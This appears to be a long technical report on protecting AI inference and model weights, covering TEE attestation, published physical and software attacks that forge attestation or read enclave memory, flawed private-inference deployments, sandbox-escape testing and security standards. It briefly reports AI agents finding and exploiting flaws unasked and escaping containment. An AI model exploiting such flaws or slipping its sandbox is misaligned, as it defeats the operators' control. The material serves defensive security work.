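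Apple puts the measurements of all the service's software in a public append-only log, like the one Sigstore keeps for signatures. Before sending a request, the device checks the reports from a group of servers and encrypts the request only for those whose measurements appear in the log. To run a version that recorded users' requests, Apple would have to log that version too, where researchers could find it.

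Researchers may not catch cheating by Apple in time, because Apple promises only to publish each version's software within 90 days of logging it. The log therefore does more to deter cheating than to prevent it. Apple also released source code for the component that creates and checks the reports, and AppleInsider describes rewards starting at $50,000 for people who find flaws.

The servers have no remote shell and no general logging system, so administrators can't look at a request even during an outage. Only measurements and error records in a predefined format can leave the servers. Each server generates new random encryption keys for its data disk every time it restarts, which makes any data written before the restart unreadable.

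Apple assumed that an attacker might physically break into one server. It photographs components at high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks at the data centre. An outside company relays requests and hides users' internet addresses, so an attacker who controls one server can't easily steer a chosen person's requests to it.

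Few companies could copy this design, because Apple makes the chips, the operating system and the phones. This integration is also the design's main weakness, because users still have to trust Apple for both the hardware that signs the reports and the software that checks them.

### Later services

Private Cloud Compute deletes each request after answering it. In September, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) introduced lasting memory across a user's devices for Google's rival service, Private AI Compute. Memory makes the security problem harder. Xie and colleagues note that a TEE with stored data has to detect when its host gives it an older copy, which would still decrypt correctly. Otherwise, a conversation the user had deleted might reappear in the assistant's memory.

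Cohere added TEEs to Model Vault, a service that gives each business customer its own model server. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere plans to publish all its serving software so outside auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data. Until then, attestation lets customers verify that the server runs the program Cohere named, but they have to trust Cohere about what the program does.

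OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference too (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*).

### Physical attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that read or change a TEE's memory with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. A fourth followed in 2026.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory type | TEEs affected | Access needed |
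|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under $50 | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Physical access to the server |
| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | DDR4 | SGX | Physical access to the server |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the newer type | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Physical access and control of the kernel |
| DDRop (2026) | Under $200 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Brief physical access and control of the server's software |

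All four attacks exploit shortcuts in how processors encrypt large memories. WireTap and TEE.fail work because the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. According to Intel, WireTap's researchers recorded these results and built a dictionary to translate them back. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the later attack as extending this method to newer processors.

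Battering RAM can change memory as well as read it. According to The Hacker News (2025), its board behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. TechRadar's *Battering down the doors* puts the cost at under $50, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 that covers both Battering RAM and WireTap.

The TEE.fail attack did the most damage to attestation. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for any software, even software running outside a TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The same source says the attack takes about 15 minutes, while Schneier on Security's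 *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes three minutes.

The attack also affects NVIDIA's GPUs, although it doesn't target them directly. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker with the stolen keys can run AI workloads without protection while making them appear protected. A customer needs valid reports from both the processor and the GPU, and the attacker can forge the processor's report.

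Intel still maintains after TEE.fail that these physical attacks fall outside the protection it promises. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD takes the same position and says it plans no fix. The vendors never promised this protection, but customers who hear that a TEE protects them "even from the cloud provider" could easily think otherwise, because a cloud provider has physical access to the servers.

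*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. The attack uses a board that makes the memory discard a new value, so the processor reads the old one, which still decrypts correctly. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers overwrote the measurement a TDX machine uses to prove what software it started with. They also switched a victim's machine into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original state. They showed this only in TDX's default integrity mode.

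Data-centre workers are best placed to carry out such attacks. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance, and says the attack leaves no trace. A stolen attestation key can be used from anywhere, so one poorly guarded server could endanger models on well-guarded ones. A key service can limit this risk by accepting reports only from listed machines in known data centres, so that an attacker has to reach one of those machines.

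### Attacks through software and side channels

Some attacks on a TEE don't require physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. When the machine starts, AMD's security processor sets up the table that records which memory belongs to which virtual machine. The attacker changes the routing inside the chip so that the security processor writes to a device the attacker controls instead of to memory. The security processor's checks pass, but the protections are never set up. A malicious hypervisor can then read protected memory or forge valid attestation reports.

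This is worse for customers than the physical attacks, because SEV-SNP is mainly meant to exclude a malicious hypervisor. Customers should check which firmware version an attestation report lists and refuse any version with a known flaw, even if the measurement of their own software is correct.

A side channel reveals information indirectly. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. Simpler side channels exist outside the machine, such as the length of an encrypted reply. If a patient asks a medical chatbot whether a test result is serious, and "no" produces one line while "yes" produces a page of advice, an eavesdropper can guess the answer from the reply's length.

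Xie and colleagues state that their system hides the content of messages but not their length or timing. To make these harder to infer, a provider can pad replies to a few standard lengths and send tokens in batches. These measures use more bandwidth or make users wait, which is probably why NVIDIA and others exclude side channels from their guarantees.

### After the measurement

NVIDIA says attestation usually happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests. The attestation report therefore describes the machine before it processed any untrusted text. If a prompt later exploits a bug and takes over the engine, the start-up measurement doesn't change.

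Requesting a fresh report every hour can show that nobody has restarted the machine with a different image, but each report repeats the original measurement of the engine, so it would not reveal changes made to the engine since then. Linux can also measure each program file just before it runs, which would reveal a new program but not code injected into one that is already running.

Each of Apple's servers runs only code that Apple signed for that server, and it can't generate new code while running. This rules out many of the ways the running software could differ from the approved version, but engines such as vLLM often compile GPU programs at start-up and would need changes to work this way. Other operators can restart their servers frequently from the approved image, which removes an intruder who has no storage that survives a restart.

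Removing a retired image from the key policy stops new servers running it from getting the key, but servers that already have the key keep the decrypted weights in memory. The operator has to shut those servers down as well.

### Genuine software with a flaw

Xie and colleagues stress that attestation establishes which code is running but does not establish that the code is harmless. Two incidents in November 2026 show why this distinction matters in practice.

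The SGLang flaw at NEAR AI was inside the attested program. According to Miller, the attacker got in through SGLang's path for updating weights, which can turn incoming data into running code. An administrator's password is supposed to protect that path, but NEAR AI had never set one. A second bug, in the company's own proxy, let outside requests reach an administrative path.

NEAR AI publishes its configuration, so outsiders could see that a password was missing. Reviewers at teemoon, which makes an app for the service, noted in August that these paths required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. But they missed the path that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. Publishing code lets volunteers look for problems, but doesn't guarantee that they will find them before an attacker does.

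According to Miller, a breached server at Phala, another private inference company, was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts to various providers and watched for anyone trying to use them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers, then removed 125 endpoints from its list of endpoints that keep no data. Miller says Phala was apparently one of the three providers OpenRouter dropped.

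A customer's program that required a valid report before sending anything might have rejected that server. Xie and colleagues found that existing attested gateways let the client check only after it has sent the prompt, so a failed check can't stop the prompt from being sent.

Encryption between customer and TEE can also have gaps. Miller describes a flaw at Venice, a company that resells private inference. The customer's program encrypts the prompt properly, but the key for encrypting the answer is sent outside that encryption. Venice's server rewrites this part of each request, so a dishonest employee could substitute another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

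According to Miller, the software behind several of these services has had only one professional audit, of a shared component in 2025. More audits would help, but a whole engine is too large to audit completely. Xie and colleagues therefore kept the trusted part of their system, a relay between customers and model providers, to 851 lines of code. The relay adds about six milliseconds to each request. When they planted ten violations of its security rules in the code, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

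The test was small, and planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The relay only carries text to a model provider, which still has to decrypt it and run a full inference engine. Anthropic's loader is an attempt to get the same benefit inside the inference server, where most of the code would never have access to readable prompts or weights.

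## Testing, patching and judging the finished stack

Attestation can show a customer which image a server started, but not whether the firewall around the server blocks anything or whether anyone answers its alarms. Somebody has to attack each protection and record what happens to find that out.

### Turning a claim into a test

A security claim is useful to an auditor only if some result would prove it false. For example, a single message from a sandboxed program to a listener on an outside machine would disprove the claim that the program can't send data to the internet. The claim "our sandboxes are secure" is less useful because it's hard to say what would disprove it.

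| Claim | Test | Evidence to keep | When to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved programs run here | Try to start an unsigned program and a new Python script from the engine's account, and to deploy an old signed image with a known flaw | Log of refusals, with each file's digest | Daily, and after any change to the approved list |
| The engine loads only approved weights | Change one byte in a copy of the model, add an unlisted file to another copy, and try to load each | The loader's errors | Monthly, and with every new loader |
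| This sandbox has no path out | Try direct connections, name lookups, the cloud's metadata service and every service within reach, with a listener outside | Traffic record from the outer network equipment, the listener's log | Daily, and after any change to a reachable service |
| Jobs can't exchange messages | Leave a random string wherever one sandbox can write, and look for it from another | List of places tried, search results | Same |
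| Only this image can decrypt the weights | Request the key with a modified image, with debugging on, with a retired image and with an old report | The key service's log | Weekly, and whenever an image retires |
| Nobody can copy out the weights quickly | Send random data from several servers at once | Speed at the receiving end, time until someone responds | Every three months, and after network changes |
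| A severe alert stops the job | Trigger one without warning the staff on call | Time from alert to pause | Every three months |
| A fix can reach every server within a day | Send a harmless change through the emergency process | Time of each step, list of servers that missed it | Twice a year |

The tester should pair each test that should end in a refusal with one that should succeed. A key service that has crashed refuses everyone, so it would pass a test made up only of bad requests. The tester should therefore also request the key with the approved image, and check from an ordinary computer that the outside listener works. The evidence should come from a machine that the tested program can't change, because malware in a sandbox can edit the sandbox's own log.

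The intervals in the table are judgements, and standards give little guidance on them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, calls for tests that try to smuggle data out but lets each organisation decide how often to run them. It is more specific about hardware. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, the buyer should test a sample to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation reports pass verification, and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

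### How a true claim becomes false

Suppose a tester shows that a sandbox can reach only a package server, which has no internet access. Another team later turns on a feature that lets the server fetch missing files from public sites. The sandbox now has a path to the internet through the server, even though nobody changed the sandbox or its firewall rules.

Other claims can also stop being true over time. Once a flaw in an approved engine image is published, an attacker would want to run that image. If a one-terabyte model is replaced with one a quarter of the size, the new model can be copied out in a quarter of the time under the same egress limit. A barrier that contained last year's model may also fail to contain this year's.

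The owner of each claim should therefore list everything the claim depends on, and any change to an item on the list should trigger the test again before the change goes live. In the example, the sandbox's list would include the package server, so the new feature would have failed the test on Wednesday morning. Such lists are never complete, so the table also includes a schedule for repeating tests.

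NIST (2026), the US standards institute, has presented a mathematical proof in the style of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to support continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof can't be used to work out how often an operator should retest. The package server example is a more practical argument for continuous monitoring and updates.

### Frontier models as testers

A language model can test a sandbox every night, far more often than a consultant, who might do it twice a year. In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, automated systems built around language models found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Models are much stronger now, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in a commercial package mirror without anyone asking them to.

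That incident is also why companies should be careful with such testers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. (US agencies now write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence", under an executive order of September 2026.) It advises companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. But it limits AI testers to environments where straying from the task couldn't harm critical systems. In practice, the company should give the tester a copy of the environment with fake secrets, on an isolated network.

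NIST, NSA and CISA also tell companies to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume after an incident. Red-teaming OpenAI's rebuilt mirror with a model before the tests restarted in July might have exposed the mirror's remaining flaws.

A model may report an escape that never happened, so the tester should have to produce something that only a real escape could yield, such as a random string stored outside the sandbox. Failed attempts are harder to interpret. If 300 independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95 per cent confident that such attempts succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. But even at a success rate of 1 per cent, about 12 of the roughly 1,200 agents on July's message board would have escaped.

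### Half a day from advisory to attack

In April 2026 the security company Sysdig set up a decoy server, or honeypot, running a vulnerable version of LMDeploy, the engine that fetched image links without checking where they led. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), the first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, using the image loader to look for cloud credentials, databases and administrative pages, and to test whether the server could contact an outside site.

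No exploit code was public at the time. The advisory named the file, the parameter and the missing check, and Sysdig argues that this is enough for a commercial language model to write a working exploit. That is plausible, though nothing in the requests shows that this attacker used a model.

The 12-hour figure may overstate how quickly attackers moved. It leaves out the advisory that LMDeploy's developers posted on their project's own page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack, which Sysdig doesn't count because few people watch individual projects. Sysdig also sells software that detects such attacks. On the other hand, attacks may have started earlier elsewhere, since a single decoy is unlikely to have received the first one. A security blog, infosecge, reports that Sysdig saw an attack on marimo, a Python notebook server, 9 hours and 41 minutes after disclosure. The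 US cybersecurity agency CISA added the marimo flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 April and gave federal agencies until 14 May to fix it.

Two cases can't establish a typical delay, but they show that an operator can't count on having a day to patch, even for software with few users.

### What a patching schedule costs

Suppose a company installs patches every seven days and attackers start using each flaw one day after disclosure. If a flaw is disclosed less than a day before the next patch, which happens one time in seven, the company patches it before attacks begin. Otherwise, the servers are exposed for up to six days, or three on average. The average exposure across all flaws is 6/7 × 3, or about 2.6 days.

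If patches go out every P days and attacks begin after d days, with d smaller than P, the average exposure is (P − d)²/(2P) days.

| Patches go out | Attacks begin after 12.5 hours | Attacks begin after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 48% of flaws, average 2.8 hours | None |
| Every 7 days | 93% of flaws, average 3.0 days | 86% of flaws, average 2.6 days |
| Every 30 days | 98% of flaws, average 14.5 days | 97% of flaws, average 14.0 days |

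Moving from monthly to weekly patches saves more than 11 days per flaw. Whether an attacker needs half a day or a whole day makes a difference of less than half a day, so operators gain little by arguing about attackers' exact speed.

A patching schedule like the one in the table only works if a fix exists on the day of disclosure. Several of the 2026 flaws in SGLang and LMCache became public without one.

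### Patching fast without skipping the checks

Fast patching conflicts with the checks that keep malicious code out. A three-day cooldown on new packages would have stopped both LiteLLM attacks. It would also have left an LMDeploy server open for two and a half days after the attack that Sysdig saw, even if the fix came out with the advisory. Review also delays patches. If every patch needs two days of review before it can join the next weekly release, and attacks begin after one day, every flaw leaves the servers exposed to attack, for 4.5 days on average.

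The company can avoid most of this by closing the hole first and installing the new version later.

1. Block the vulnerable path. For LMDeploy, Sysdig suggests a proxy that removes image links from requests, or turning off image models altogether. Two people should approve the change, but no new outside code enters the system.
2. Apply only the security fix to the version that is already running. Reviewers then have to read perhaps a few dozen lines instead of a whole release.
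3. Build the image, run the automatic tests from the first table, sign it, and deploy it to a few servers before the rest.
4. Remove the old image from the approved list and from the key service's policy.

A company that can finish all four steps in eight hours has no exposure in either column of the patching table. It can postpone slow work, such as comparing the quality of the model's answers before and after the patch. It shouldn't drop the signature or the second approver, because an attacker could invent an emergency to get malicious code through.

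Certification conflicts with patching, because a Common Criteria certificate doesn't cover the patched version. A company that has promised to run only certified software must either break the promise or leave the flaw in place, so it shouldn't make that promise about the engine. If a contract requires a certified engine, the company can still block access to the flaw upstream of the engine.

Good confinement gives operators more time for this work. The setting that Sysdig rates most highly against flaws like LMDeploy's makes Amazon's metadata service require a session token. An image loader that can only fetch pages cannot request one.

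If an inference server misses an update, a key service can withhold the weights from it until its image meets a minimum version. Anthropic (2026) lists a similar measure for employees' devices among the plans it published in October 2024, which is to cut off those that fall behind on critical patches.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and its current policy

An outsider judging a whole stack needs something to compare it with. The most detailed example from a leading AI company is the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard, which Anthropic began applying in May 2025. Its more than 100 controls include two-person approval for access to the model weights, stricter change management, a list of the programs that staff computers may run, and egress limits. Anthropic chose them mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers at every stage from break-in to theft.

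The October 2024 plans include provenance records for software packages, penetration tests by outside testers who imitate insiders and supply-chain attackers, and fake model weights as bait. Anthropic called these plans non-binding, so they don't establish what it runs now. At launch, Anthropic said its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

ASL-3 covers less than RAND's level 3, which is meant to withstand insiders. On 14 May 2025, about a week before the ASL-3 controls took effect, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

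Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It also says that security roughly at RAND's level 4 would probably be necessary once models can replace the scarce experts needed for new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following the recommendation alone, because if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful will determine the pace of development.

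That argument applies more strongly to pausing development than to security. A company that protects its weights better than its rivals do can still compete with them, although it has probably slowed its researchers and spent more money than they have.

### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 draft aims much higher, at defending against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion. It is meant to let AI companies reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

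The web edition of the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families. They add to SP 800-53, a much longer US government catalogue, which companies would also have to follow. The draft covers only things a company must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

Under the draft, the weights stay in enclaves on a network with no outside connections. Only tested and signed code runs there, and researchers can't type in code and try it next to the weights. AI-written experiments run elsewhere, in confined machines. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and anything too large for its limited outgoing connection leaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could prevent training one model across several sites. A public chatbot couldn't run on such a network.

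They also say that current chips fall short in three ways:

- On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code checking depend on the main processor's TEE, so whoever breaks that processor weakens the GPU too.
- Manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks.
- No current chip stops a hostile host from running approved operations in an order that leaks data. One remedy is to combine many operations into a single program and verify that program as a whole.

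This version has no measures specifically for misaligned models, although it counts them as a kind of insider. This gap looks larger since the attack on Hugging Face. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice doesn't reach level 5, and that on the present path companies will probably automate AI research before they reach that level.

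### NIST's unfinished overlays

An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, with instructions for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes a project to write overlays for five uses of AI, including language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents.

So far, NIST's series gives operators little they can use. In January, NIST (2026) planned to issue the first drafts by the end of June and finish the series in 2027. The project's page, updated on 20 October, still has only a concept paper and an outline. The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down, but it names sensible controls, including penetration tests, process isolation, provenance and data theft prevention. It assumes that the organisation already meets NIST's moderate baseline.

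In November, NIST (2026) also published a new draft of the list of attacks behind the overlays. The draft concentrates on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

### European law

Of the rules covered here, only the European Union's carry fines. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices that companies sell in the EU. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report since 11 September 2026 any flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities a warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack, details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The wider duties, to sell products without known exploitable flaws and to supply security updates, begin on 11 December 2027.

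The act largely leaves out volunteers who give software away and services that customers only use over the internet. A firm that sells an appliance containing llama.cpp has to report an exploited flaw in it, but llama.cpp's unpaid maintainers generally don't.

Makers may assess most products themselves, but hypervisors and container runtimes, on which most sandboxes depend, generally need an outside assessor. The maker of an operating system can avoid outside assessment by following an official European standard, once one exists. ETSI's *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026) was still an interim draft in April, with substantial changes expected before publication.

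Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the machines that hold it. The act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It doesn't define "adequate", so companies and regulators rely on a voluntary code of practice. A company that downloads an open model and serves it to 20 customers normally has no duty under this rule.

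### Companies that grade themselves

| Yardstick | Who checks compliance | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's own executives, plus an outside review of procedures about once a year | Redacted Risk Reports every three to six months, a redacted list of safety goals |
| SL5 draft | Nobody yet | The draft, but no company's results |
| NIST overlays | Nobody, since their use is voluntary | Outlines and drafts |
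| Cyber Resilience Act | National authorities, with self-assessment for most products | Warnings to affected users, while reports go to the authorities |
| AI Act, for the most powerful models | The European Commission's AI Office | Little, mostly summaries that developers publish |

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument that its models are safe, and adds, "They decide what is a good argument." GovAI is less critical in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It values the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. On balance, it prefers honesty about limits to commitments that a company won't keep.

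Anthropic concedes in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are good enough, and that no established organisations do such reviews yet. Since April, the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to demand an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report unredacted, and the company promises to protect staff who report violations. Anthropic (2026) says it withholds details because publishing them would help attackers.

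These are real checks, but they leave a gap on security. The annual review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not how well they worked, so a company could pass it with an egress limit that doesn't work. A full outside review is required only if the trust requests one, or if a report on a model that can automate AI research omits important information.

A reviewer could close much of that gap by choosing a few rows from a table like the first one here, arriving unannounced and watching the tests run. The public would learn only which claims held and which failed, and this would help an attacker very little if the company fixed the failures before the results came out.
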